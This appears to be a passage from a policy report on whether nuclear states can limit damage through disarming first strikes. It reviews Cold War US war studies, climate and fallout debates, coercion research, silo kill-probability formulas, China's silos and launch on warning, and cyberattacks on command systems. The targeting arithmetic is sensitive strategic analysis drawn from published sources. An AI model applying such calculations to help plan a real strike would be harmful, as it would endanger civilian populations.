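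Bundy's argument depends on the stakes. A leader who saw an extraordinary prize, or who thought the chance of losing the city was very low, might take a risk that Bundy thought no sane person would take. But for peacetime coercion, which is this report's main subject, the loss of one city is a much better guide to the required standard than McNamara's 20 percent.

### Soot, fallout and the attacker's own strike

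Climate effects depend on all the explosions in the war, including the attacker's own, whereas the damage described so far comes from warheads that land on the attacker's territory.

Large city fires put soot into the air. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out fairly quickly. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the surface. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the published studies largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether the soot would get there.

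Scientists are split roughly along institutional lines. Those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling. In their models, a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, or more. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, think severe disruption is unlikely. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a first-strike posture has influenced their judgment, though he accepts that criticism of the civilian models is often fair. The National Academies committee mostly declined to say which side was more credible. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

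How large a war must be to cause serious climate effects is therefore also disputed. Since 2007, civilian scientists have modeled wars between India and Pakistan and found harmful cooling, with one study projecting a decade of reduced rice production in China. The National Academies committee proposed 150 warheads as a standard scenario for a regional war of this kind, alongside larger scenarios of 400 and 2,000. If the civilian scientists are right, the effects begin in the low hundreds of warheads or below, provided the targets are cities, but if the weapons laboratories are right, even a much larger war might not cause them. The committee's only smaller scenario is a single explosion, so it has no scenario near Glaser and Fetter's ten-warhead threshold. Ten burning cities would presumably produce much less soot than a hundred, and the direct damage would be the greater concern.

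A disarming strike could easily exceed these numbers. Hitting each of China's 320 new desert silos with two warheads, the number Daugherty and colleagues assumed for American silos, would take 640. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that a first strike could therefore threaten the attacker's own survival even if there was almost no retaliation, which later researchers have called "self-assured destruction". This is a serious argument against a strike that burns many cities, but a weaker one against a strike aimed mainly at desert silos, where there is little to burn. Most of the ocean studies that the National Academies committee reviewed had assumed attacks on densely built cities. A real disarming strike would fall somewhere between these two cases, since ports, airfields and command posts are often in or near urban areas.

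Fallout also depends on how high the weapons explode. An explosion high in the air sends radioactive material into the upper atmosphere, and it comes down over months or years, spread thinly across the world. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, and much of the radioactive material falls within a day, heavily contaminating a long strip downwind. Silos are hard enough that planners usually want at least one ground burst on each. The Office of Technology Assessment compared two attacks on American silos with 550-kiloton weapons. Two air bursts per silo would kill 1 percent of the population, while one air burst and one ground burst would kill 3 percent.

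Most of this local fallout would land on the country under attack and its neighbors. The attacker would receive more diffuse fallout, and the National Academies study doesn't help estimate the harm from it because its terms of reference excluded fallout. But after heavy casualties, a government with a few warheads left would have little reason to spare the attacker's cities. In 1974 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that a limited attack on military targets might kill 15,000 to 25,000 people. A year later, after outside experts had questioned its assumptions, the Pentagon estimated 3 to 16 million deaths from a broad attack on American nuclear forces. Daugherty and colleagues estimated 13 to 34 million from an attack with almost 3,000 warheads, and expected similar results for an American attack on the Soviet Union.

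### What shelters and evacuation could save

Civil defense can save many people cheaply, at least at first. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966) estimated that $800 million would add 50 million useful shelter spaces and save another 3 to 4 percent of the population, or 6 to 8 million people. Another $1 billion spent on purpose-built shelters would have saved less than 1 percent. The same memorandum projected that in 1971 about 28 percent of Americans would die even if the United States struck first.

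These shelters were rated by how much radiation they kept out. They would protect people much less inside a large fire, and even against radiation they help less once people have to go outside. Daugherty and colleagues considered someone who spends two days behind a perfect shield and then goes outside for only two hours a day. Sheltering would cut that person's total dose by a factor of only about 20. Contaminated food and water would add to that dose.

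Evacuation gets people away from the fires, but it takes time and the enemy can see it. This is a particular problem for a state planning a disarming strike, which needs surprise to catch launchers and submarines at their bases. The enemy can also adapt by spreading its attack out over time, which the Office of Technology Assessment noted would keep people in shelters longer, delay rescue work and worsen the economic disruption. Shelters and evacuation can reduce deaths, but they would not save the cities themselves, so they do almost nothing to bring damage limitation close to perfect.

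### How small the leak has to be

The table converts these thresholds into leak rates, assuming 200-kiloton warheads aimed at American cities. The first two rows show the leak rate at which the threshold number of warheads arrives on average, and the last row uses the formula from the probability models. The largest arsenal is Russia's 1,596 missile warheads.

| Leak must stay below | 50 warheads | 600 warheads | 1,596 warheads |
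|---|---|---|---|
| To deny assured destruction (117 arrivals) | no limit | 20% | 7% |
| To keep arrivals under ten | 20% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| For a 95% chance that none arrives | 1 in 975 | 1 in 11,700 | 1 in 31,000 |

Fifty such warheads could not meet McNamara's standard for assured destruction even if all of them got through. For the larger arsenals, the gap between denying assured destruction and near-perfect protection is a factor of more than 2,000. Requiring high confidence makes the middle row stricter too. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than ten of 600 warheads arrive, the average number arriving must be no more than about 5.4, a leak rate of 0.9 percent.

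The table has no row for the more modest aim of reducing damage, because what that aim requires depends on which of Glaser and Fetter's thresholds is right. If a country keeps getting meaningfully worse off up to 40 equivalent megatons, a defense that lets through 60 warheads of a 600-warhead attack is worth having. If ten warheads would bring down the economy and everything that depends on it, the same defense would achieve very little. On that view, even modest damage limitation against a large arsenal is harder than denying assured destruction.

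## The historical record: governments that sought damage limitation and how leaders used it

American planners spent much of the Cold War making calculations like these with secret intelligence and actual war plans, and many of their papers are now public. No other government has held so large a nuclear lead over its main rival. If any state has come close to near-perfect damage limitation, these papers are a likely place to find evidence of it.

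### Early superiority and what planners meant by "prevailing"

From 1945 until the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, no country could answer an American nuclear attack in kind. Truman-era studies of an atomic air offensive did not estimate what a Soviet attack would do to the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), a guide to declassified war studies. But the monopoly gave the United States a limited advantage. For most of that time it had a few dozen bombs at most, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

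Under President Eisenhower, a small, highly secret staff called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee analyzed a hypothetical nuclear war each year and estimated the losses on both sides. In its 1957 study, American bombers left the Soviet Union with no means of attacking the United States again, but only after a Soviet attack had killed 46 to 85 million Americans. In the 1958 study, 50 million out of 179 million Americans died, and the Subcommittee still thought the "balance of strength" would favor the United States.

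Planners called this kind of outcome "prevailing". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961) repeats an earlier conclusion that a successful attack on a mix of military and urban targets should allow the United States to prevail in a general war. Officially, that meant surviving as a nation while the enemy lost the will and ability to fight. The Subcommittee had warned in 1959 that even this would become questionable once the Soviets had long-range missiles. American officials in these years were confident of coming out ahead, but they expected retaliation to kill tens of millions of people.

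### A first-strike plan for the Berlin crisis

In the summer of 1961, the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin, and the only American plan for nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. A full-strength attack under the plan would have launched about 3,400 weapons and was expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, thought an attack of that size would alert the Soviets and make retaliation inevitable. His *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) outlined a much smaller attack.

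The sketch began with 88 aim points: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases from which they could reach America, and 16 points at ICBM sites. The staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62 aim points for the first. About a third of those were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. To allow for a quarter of the aircraft dropping out on the way, the sketch called for 55. They would fan out, cross the border at low altitude and drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths, and probably not many more than 500,000.

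American deaths were much harder to estimate. Kaysen wrote that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could reach their targets. Even if only a few megatons landed on cities, 5 to 13 million Americans would die, because a small number of large weapons could practically wipe out New York and Chicago.

Kaysen acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. The 25 percent loss rate was "quite arbitrary" and assumed that Soviet air defenses would shoot down nothing. The United States could target only four of the possible eight ICBM sites. Soviet submarines might be at sea, and some bombers might already be in the air with bombs on board. Under the formula from the probability models, if the raid had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of the 62 first-wave aim points, it would destroy all of them only about 4 percent of the time. For the existing war plan, which sent several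 weapons at many targets, planners expected an average chance of 87 percent that at least one weapon would explode on a given aim point.

So Kaysen relied on Soviet restraint as well as destruction to limit the damage. The United States would hold back most of its force, spare Soviet cities, and tell Khrushchev that those cities would survive only if he left American cities alone. Kaysen called the strength of these incentives "a matter of speculation".

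President Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask about it. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes a September 20 meeting at which General Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command, doubted the estimate that the Soviets had only about 20 ICBM launch pads. Power advised striking first if general nuclear war was inevitable, once the United States had located the key targets. Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. A week later he was told that alert crews with fueled missiles could launch in 5 to 10 minutes, while crews on routine standby could take up to three hours. Kaysen's raid needed 15 minutes from first bomb to last, so it might have been too slow against an alert force even if every bomber arrived undetected.

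The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, tacitly rejected Kaysen's limited option, and Kennedy instead used the American lead to signal Soviet leaders. On October 21 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, hinted in a speech that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviets had. Khrushchev had dropped the Berlin deadline four days earlier, so the speech can't explain that decision, though Soviet leaders already knew of their own weakness.

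A 1994 article by James Galbraith in The American Prospect treated a July 1961 briefing by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee as a plan for an American pre-emptive strike. The National Security Archive considers this a misreading, because the briefing described a Soviet surprise attack and the American response. But the Archive's guide also notes that the Subcommittee did study American pre-emption in 1962 and 1963.

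### The 1963 finding

The 1962 study still put the "net balance" in America's favor whichever side struck first. But Kennedy said in a White House recording from that December, transcribed in Coleman's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, that a first strike would bring "an inordinate amount of damage" because the United States could not be sure enough of its targets. He said some might be hardened, and the Soviets might have submarines.

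The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963), the following year's study, quantified this using a set of imaginary wars for each year from 1964 to 1968. Its assumptions were fairly favorable to an American attacker: the United States knew where at least 90 percent of Soviet ICBM sites were, and the Soviets fired no missiles in retaliation until a weapon had exploded on their soil.

| Imaginary war | Soviet weapons delivered | Megatons | American dead |
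|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Soviets strike first | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| 1964, United States strikes first | 108 | 662 | 63 million |
| 1968, United States strikes first with much stronger forces | 106 | 950 | 51 million |

A US first strike in 1964 would have cut the number of Soviet weapons delivered by about three-quarters, but American deaths by only about a third. The Soviets would have aimed their surviving weapons at cities, where the first few weapons kill the most people.

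For the war in the last row, the Subcommittee assumed the United States had enough missiles to destroy 99 percent of the unprotected Soviet missiles and 98 percent of the hardened ones, counting only missiles whose positions it knew. American air defenses let through only 5 percent of the bombs and air-launched missiles. Missile defenses deterred direct missile attacks on 23 cities, and blast shelters in those cities held 34 million people. Even so, 51 million Americans died. Submarines delivered a little under a third of the megatonnage. The largest share came from ICBMs, including those the United States had not located well enough to target. Better warheads would not have helped against those.

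General Leon Johnson, the Subcommittee's director, told Kennedy in September 1963 that there was "no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable damage" (National Security Archive, 2018). Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The Subcommittee's written finding was narrower, covering only 1964 to 1968 and the weapons then planned. The Subcommittee also called for new offensive and defensive systems. It thought an effective nationwide missile defense would change the results more than any other single military development.

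Other insiders were more hopeful. The declassified study *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* saw "substantial promise" in combining a first strike with better defenses against one possible Soviet force, without much extra spending. Against a tougher force, it expected that the Soviets could still do great damage, but it gave no calculations. It considered that force too unlikely by 1970 to justify despair. This optimism depended on which force the Soviets chose to build, and it had disappeared by the time of Clifford's 1968 memorandum.

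### Kent's study and the price of canceling a gain

The Soviets could have gotten around an American missile defense without exhausting it. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee considered a hypothetical defense of 23 metropolitan areas with 69 million people. Exhausting it would take some 3,600 warheads or other re-entry bodies, after which further warheads could kill 63 million people. But the Soviets could explode 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside the defended zones and kill 47 million people with fallout. A modest shelter program would save 30 million of them, but the Soviets could then switch to 42 warheads of 100 megatons each, producing radiation intense enough to weaken the shelters' protection. They could also avoid the missile defense by having agents smuggle bombs into cities and merchant ships lower them into harbors.

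Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, treated this kind of move and countermove as a budget problem. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, had asked Kent to compare everything that might limit damage: strike forces, missile and air defenses, warning systems and shelters. The work took most of a year, according to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*. A January 1964 version, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964), is subtitled "a rationale for the allocation of resources by the US and the USSR".

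The outline starts with curves of the damage that Soviet attacks of different sizes would do, then adds civil defense and then missile defense. Next it links missile defense to bomber defense, which makes sense because an enemy blocked on one route can use the other. The analyst looks for the best way to divide a given budget among all three, moving money from one program to another until the last dollar saves as much in each. The outline then turns to what it would cost to keep up with larger Soviet attacks.

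Such a calculation gives an exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend for each dollar the attacker spends to restore the damage it could do. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the Soviets could cancel a $30 billion American program for $10 billion, and the United States would have to spend another $30 billion to regain the lost protection. The ratio tends to worsen as the defender seeks more protection, because the cheapest gains come first, and a state seeking near-perfect protection must also buy the most expensive ones. In McNamara's 1966 figures, the first shelter program would have cost roughly $100 to $130 per life saved, and the next more than $500.

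McNamara made assured destruction the basis for sizing American strategic forces, but he did not change the war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), to match. The National Security Archive found that guidance from 1964 still required a 95 percent expectancy of damage to the highest-priority nuclear targets and told commanders to limit damage "to the maximum extent practicable". McNamara later conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives."

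A bad exchange ratio is less decisive when the defender is much richer. With its much larger economy, the United States could outspend Russia at 3 to 1 if it cared enough. A technology that made defenses much cheaper would also change the ratio. But neither greater wealth nor cheaper defenses would remove the warheads Russia already has, and the defender has to pay for protection against those before any race begins.

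### Why Washington kept competing after 1970

American leaders built more than a force that was able to retaliate, which suggests they had not fully accepted the stalemate. In 1969 the smallest option in the war plan still aimed about 1,750 weapons at Soviet nuclear forces. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle*, notes that after treaties fixed rough equality in numbers, both superpowers competed for advantages in quality.

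In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green argues that American officials doubted the nuclear stalemate was secure. They thought new technology might undo it, feared that the Soviets might develop that technology first, and worried that allies and enemies would respond to the appearance of an advantage even if its military value was uncertain. Some of them valued arms control partly because limits on the number of weapons shifted the competition toward quality, where the United States was stronger. Accurate missiles and submarine tracking fit this pattern, and the Strategic Defense Initiative later extended the competition into space.

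Green's account of motives is persuasive, and it is evidence against the claim that governments simply accepted mutual vulnerability. It is weaker evidence of what a strike would have achieved. Even an astonishingly successful attack on the Soviet arsenal of the 1980s could have failed to protect American cities. Loss also notes that historians still debate whether the United States seriously sought a disarming first strike in the later Cold War. Officials could reasonably have wanted a partial advantage without believing that a complete one was possible.

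### Whether partial superiority buys leverage

A partial advantage would still matter for coercion if it made opponents back down. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested this on 26 pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises since 1945, counting each pair once from either side to give 52 observations. After controlling for factors such as conventional strength and how near the crisis was to each state, Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way. Kroenig proposes that a state with less to lose in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one.

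In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compared more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behavior. They found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even after they adjusted for how states choose when to make threats.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear powers, which a state could win by defending what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied only attempts to force a change, which are usually harder, and included many targets without nuclear weapons. Deciding who won also takes judgment. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the weaker Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, but Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. With only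 26 pairs, a few such decisions can noticeably affect the results. The state with more warheads has also often had other advantages, whose effects a statistical model can only partly separate out.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases are especially relevant to a state that hopes to escape retaliation altogether, because a nuclear power is already safe from nuclear retaliation when it threatens a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally willing to avenge it. If that safety were enough to make other countries obey, such threats should have worked unusually well. The comparison is imperfect because few of the disputes were important enough for anyone to believe the threatening state would use nuclear weapons. Threats from a leader who had just disarmed a major rival might be much easier to believe.

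Kroenig returned to the argument in 2017, in a letter criticizing Glaser and Fetter's case against seeking damage limitation against China. He objected to their use of a damage threshold, arguing that any president would want to save as many people as possible, and maintained that superiority strengthens deterrence even when both sides can retaliate. He added that no nuclear-armed state had ever made a militarized threat to compel a state with nuclear superiority over it. In a companion letter, Green and Long argued that a damage-limiting capability "need not be ironclad" to affect a crisis, because the weaker side only has to believe that its opponent is more willing to gamble.

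In reply, Glaser and Fetter accepted that unequal vulnerability can affect bargaining, but maintained that the advantage is small while the stronger side still faces terrible damage. The record supports them in such cases. Kennedy had an enormous lead in 1961 and still sought a settlement. Kroenig's position is also more modest than it may seem. The letter calls completely denying China a deterrent "increasingly difficult if not impossible" and recommends accepting that China will keep some ability to retaliate.

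### What past restraint can tell us

No president ordered a disarming strike, but the studies presidents received from 1957 onward estimated tens of millions of American deaths. In Kaysen's more optimistic sketch, 5 to 13 million people would still die if a few megatons reached cities. Decisions not to strike under those conditions are very weak evidence of what a leader would do if advisers could credibly promise that almost no weapons would get through.

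The years of the American nuclear monopoly are a better test, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Truman did not launch a preventive war, and Eisenhower later ruled one out as policy. This is some evidence that moral and political restraint can hold without the fear of nuclear retaliation. But the evidence covers only one country over a few years. The American arsenal was small and Western Europe was exposed, so caution might explain the restraint as much as principle does.

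Restraint in peacetime is also a poor guide to how leaders would act in a crisis when war seems to be coming anyway. In 1961 General Power argued for striking first under that condition, and Kaysen wrote that the real choice might be between the small raid and the full war plan, with no option of staying out. Better damage limitation might make a first strike more likely in a crisis even if it didn't weaken restraint in peacetime.

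## Attack simulations: silos, launch on warning and command systems

Kennedy's advisers worked from secret intelligence, but the formulas for calculating the results of a strike on missile silos are public. Outside analysts have used much the same formulas for decades, and their results are the main evidence that silos no longer protect their missiles.

### How a silo calculation works

The calculation begins with two distances. The lethal radius is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. It is larger for a more powerful warhead and smaller for a harder silo. (Analysts measure hardness by the blast pressure a silo can take, in pounds per square inch, or psi.) The circular error probable, or CEP, measures accuracy: half the warheads land within that distance of the aim point. The last ingredient is reliability, the chance that everything from the engines to the warhead works.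 Then

> chance of destroying the silo = reliability × (1 − 0.5 to the power of (lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

Accuracy matters much more than yield in destroying a silo. A warhead's lethal radius grows only with roughly the cube root of its yield, so halving the CEP helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a missile ten times as accurate could destroy the same silo with a thousandth of the yield.

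In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press used standard formulas to estimate the chance that American missiles would destroy a silo that can withstand 3,000 psi. For a single Minuteman III with the same warhead, the chance was about 54 percent in 1985 and 74 percent in 2017. The missile's CEP had reportedly fallen from 183 meters to 120. Both results fit a lethal radius of about 233 meters and a reliability of 80 percent. On those figures, about a third of the warheads that worked would have landed too far away to destroy the silo in 1985, compared with about 7 percent in 2017. The best submarine-launched missile improved more, with its chance of destroying the silo rising from 9 percent to 80 percent.

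Once nearly every working warhead hits, the chance of destroying a silo depends mainly on missile reliability. A missile that fails one time in five can destroy its target at most 80 percent of the time, however accurate it is, so the attacker needs at least two warheads per silo. Extra warheads used to be less useful because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables or deflects another. The dust from a near miss can do this to later warheads, and it takes about 20 minutes to settle. A missile that fails in flight throws up no dust, so it doesn't obstruct the next warhead. Lieber and Press argue that because misses have become rare, planners can now usefully aim a third warhead at the same silo. They also credit two other changes with making attacks more effective: a new fuse that corrects for some errors by changing the height of the explosion, and software that lets crews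 quickly send a replacement when a missile fails soon after launch.

In Lieber and Press's model, two 1985 Minuteman warheads per silo would have left about 42 of 200 hardened silos intact. They also modeled the best submarine-launched missile of 2017, assuming 90 percent reliability because they thought the traditional 80 percent was too low. The expected number of surviving silos was zero if the attacker either replaced missiles that failed or aimed a third warhead at each silo.

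That zero is a rounded average. If three warheads are aimed at each silo and each independently has a 90 percent chance of destroying it, an average of one silo in 1,000 survives. For 200 silos, that means an average of 0.2 survivors and an 18 percent chance that at least one missile survives. The average is far below 42, but a leader who wanted 95 percent confidence of destroying every missile would not have it.

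Accuracy could also make a strike much less deadly for the country under attack. Lieber and Press used Pentagon fallout software to simulate attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. In the simulations, ten 455-kiloton warheads killed millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, exploding high enough to avoid most fallout, killed about as many as a conventional operation might, provided the sites were outside cities. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that weapons of less than a kiloton could cut deaths from an attack on American silos from 1–7 million to 10,000–40,000. An attack on all American nuclear forces would still kill several million, because bomber bases and deeply buried command posts require larger weapons.

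A less deadly strike would give the survivors more reason to spare the attacker's cities. But the small weapons in the North Korean example are bombs that must be delivered by aircraft, and a large country with good air defenses and missiles ready to fire would probably see the aircraft coming. Fetter and Sankaran think quantum navigation sensors, which they expect to be practical in 10 to 20 years, might help make missiles precise enough to do the same job.

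### China's silos, from twenty to hundreds

For many years China had only about 20 silo missiles that could reach American cities. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter calculated the effect of an American first strike with 40 warheads, two per silo, assuming that US intelligence had found every operational silo. They estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that no missile would survive and at least a 90 percent chance that no more than one would. If the United States could detect failed launches and send replacements in time, the chance that none would survive rose to at least 90 percent.

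China had hidden the silos under camouflage and reportedly built decoys. But according to some accounts, it kept the missiles without fuel or warheads in peacetime, so it could not have launched them before an attack arrived. Against this one part of China's force, the United States may have come close to near-perfect damage limitation, and Glaser and Fetter note that it had not made a dedicated effort to do so. China also had mobile missiles that could hit Japan, Taiwan and Guam, and those would have been much harder to destroy.

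Chinese scholarship gives a similar picture. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's force against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured". Wu concludes that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. In another paper, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the idea behind this "first strike uncertainty". China doesn't have to be sure that it can retaliate, as long as its opponent can't be confident of destroying its whole force. Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter. At the top of Glaser and Fetter's range, little uncertainty would have remained about the silos.

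China has since added the 320 desert silos and about 30 more in the mountains for older liquid-fuel missiles. Glaser and Fetter's range implies that each of the 20 old silos had a 1 in 390 to 1 in 34 chance of surviving. The table applies the same odds to the desert fields. The middle column shows the case where China has loaded 100 of the silos, roughly what the Pentagon believes, and the attacker can't tell which.

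| Two warheads per silo | 20 old silos | 320 silos, 100 loaded | 320 silos, all loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads used | 40 | 640 | 640 |
| Missiles surviving, on average | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 2.9 | 0.8 to 9.4 |
| Chance that none survives | 55% to 95% | 5% to 77% | less than 0.01% to 44% |

These figures assume that the new silos are no harder than the old ones and that failures are independent, neither of which is certain. The strike would still destroy more than 97 percent of the missiles in the fields, which would count as substantial damage limitation by most standards, but the attacker would no longer have a good chance of destroying all of them.

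If all 320 silos are loaded, aiming three warheads at each brings the chance that none survives back up to between 20 and 96 percent. But that takes 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed, and leaves the rest to cover China's other forces and Russia. Conventional weapons could replace few of these warheads, since Kristensen and colleagues note that the silo fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

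Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, also responded to China's growth by urging American leaders to reconsider their basic planning principles, including the ban on deliberately targeting civilians, as a possible way to avoid a costly new arms competition. A force that threatens cities does not have to grow each time the enemy builds another silo. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, the introduction to a set of articles on new technology and retaliation, is more pessimistic about counterforce. Glaser judges American prospects for damage limitation to be "poor and declining", taking mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defense together.

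### Whether the missiles will still be there

All of these calculations assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, as did Lieber and Press's best-known model. In a 2006 article also called *The End of MAD?*, and a companion essay in *Foreign Affairs*, they simulated a surprise American attack on Russia while its forces were at peacetime readiness, with submarines in port and mobile missiles in their garrisons. The simulated attack relied on weapons that Russia would have trouble detecting, such as submarine-launched missiles fired from the Pacific, where its radar coverage had gaps. The attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range weapon, even if American warheads were 20 percent less accurate than expected or Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

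Those tests varied how well the weapons worked, but the model's weakest assumption was that the attack would come as a surprise. A single submarine at sea, or a launch order in the last few minutes before impact, would have allowed retaliation. Lieber and Press did not claim that a real attack was sure to succeed. In 2017 they listed launch on warning among the things they had not modeled, and offered their figures more as evidence of a trend than as a measure of any particular arsenal's vulnerability. Russia has built new warning radars since 2006.

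If a strike would destroy 99 percent of the missiles it caught in 100 loaded silos, one would survive on average. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the enemy launches all its missiles before the strike arrives, the average number that escape rises to 10.9, and perfect warheads would reduce it only to 10. To be 95 percent confident that no missile escapes, the attacker must keep the chance of a timely launch below 5 percent, no matter how good its warheads are.

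To launch on warning, a country must complete several steps before the attacking missiles arrive. Satellites must detect the missiles' hot exhaust, and ground radars may then have to confirm the attack. Officers must assess the warning and reach the leader, who must decide and send an order that the crews can verify. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China's satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command center in three or four minutes. That leaves roughly 25 minutes of an ICBM's flight for the remaining steps. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would leave much less time. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) cites Kristensen's estimate that a Chinese launch-on-warning posture would allow only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

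China seems to be acquiring the equipment for launch on warning, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". Estimates of its warning satellites range from three to five, and it has large radars at several sites. Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026) notes that in 2019 President Putin singled out the warning system as an area for Russian help. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, China fired several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, which suggests that it can launch from many silos rapidly. Cheng cites a November 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who judged that China had met or nearly met the technical requirements for the posture. A recent Chinese white paper stopped short of confirming the Pentagon's account, and no one outside China knows what share of the silos would be on alert.

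Kristensen and colleagues describe a Chinese exercise in November 2021 in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander had the crews fire on the spot. The Chinese report did not give the battalion's role, which may have been conventional, so the exercise is better evidence of how Chinese officers train than of the country's nuclear policy.

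Some of the new silos might also be unable to fire on time. In spring 2024 Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. American intelligence had reported that corruption in China's missile forces had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. The Pentagon thinks China has probably fixed them, and an attacker could not safely assume otherwise.

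A bigger weakness is that China keeps most of its warheads in storage in peacetime, and warning can't help a missile that has no warhead fitted. A complete surprise attack might therefore work better against China than against Russia. But the attacker would also have to destroy the stored warheads, many of which are in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains. Kristensen and colleagues also report underground facilities at the new silo fields that could hold warheads, and crews would probably fit the warheads there. If so, China could arm its silo-based missiles in a crisis without the road and rail convoys that Glaser and Fetter expected to reveal the preparations.

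An attacker might try to blind the warning system first. China's warning satellites are an obvious target because they are few and sit in high, fixed positions. But losing several at once would itself warn China of an attack. Fetter and Sankaran expect that countries could make such systems much harder to disable by putting the sensors on hundreds of small satellites in low orbit.

Launch on warning has its own danger, because warnings are sometimes wrong. In 1979 a training scenario on the computers of the North American air defense command looked to duty officers like a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. China's operators would be new to such decisions. Cheng adds that they might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, a serious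 risk in a war over Taiwan, where both sides would fire many conventional missiles.

The usual safeguards against false alarms are to require two different kinds of sensor to agree and to keep the option of waiting until a warhead has exploded. Both take time, which gives an attacker a somewhat better chance, so a government that worries mainly about a disarming strike will cut these checks. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that improved American capabilities might push China toward a larger force or toward launch on warning. A state that built up its counterforce weapons might therefore increase its own risk of suffering a nuclear attack by mistake.

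### Stopping the order to fire

Attacks on leaders and communications appeal to planners because they could delay the order to launch. If the order arrives half an hour late, the missiles will still be in their silos when the attacking warheads land, and the silo calculations apply again. Fetter and Sankaran note that disabling command and communications could in theory put land missiles, submarines and bombers out of action together, which would be hard to do by attacking the weapons themselves.

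An attack on command could kill the leaders (known as decapitation), destroy headquarters and transmitters, or interfere with computers and networks. AI could make such interference more effective. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door that outsiders could have used to send launch orders to American missile submarines. More recently it has identified serious cyber vulnerabilities in new weapons, including its next missile submarine and ICBM. Fetter and Sankaran think it plausible that Russian and Chinese systems have similar flaws.

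Several cyberattacks have helped ordinary military operations. During NATO's air campaign against Serbia, a secret Pentagon unit fed false information into Serbian air defenses through a listening device that the CIA had planted in the telephone system. In 2007 Israel reportedly blinded Syrian air defenses while its aircraft bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor. Serbia and Syria were much weaker than their attackers, and neither operation had to stop every weapon.

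Russia's attack on the ViaSat satellite network, just before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, is a closer comparison because Russia aimed to disrupt a whole country's military command. The attack disabled the network's modems, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting. More than 100 cyberattacks on satellite systems followed during the war, and Fetter and Sankaran found none as sophisticated. They suggest that such attacks may work only once, and best when nobody expects them.

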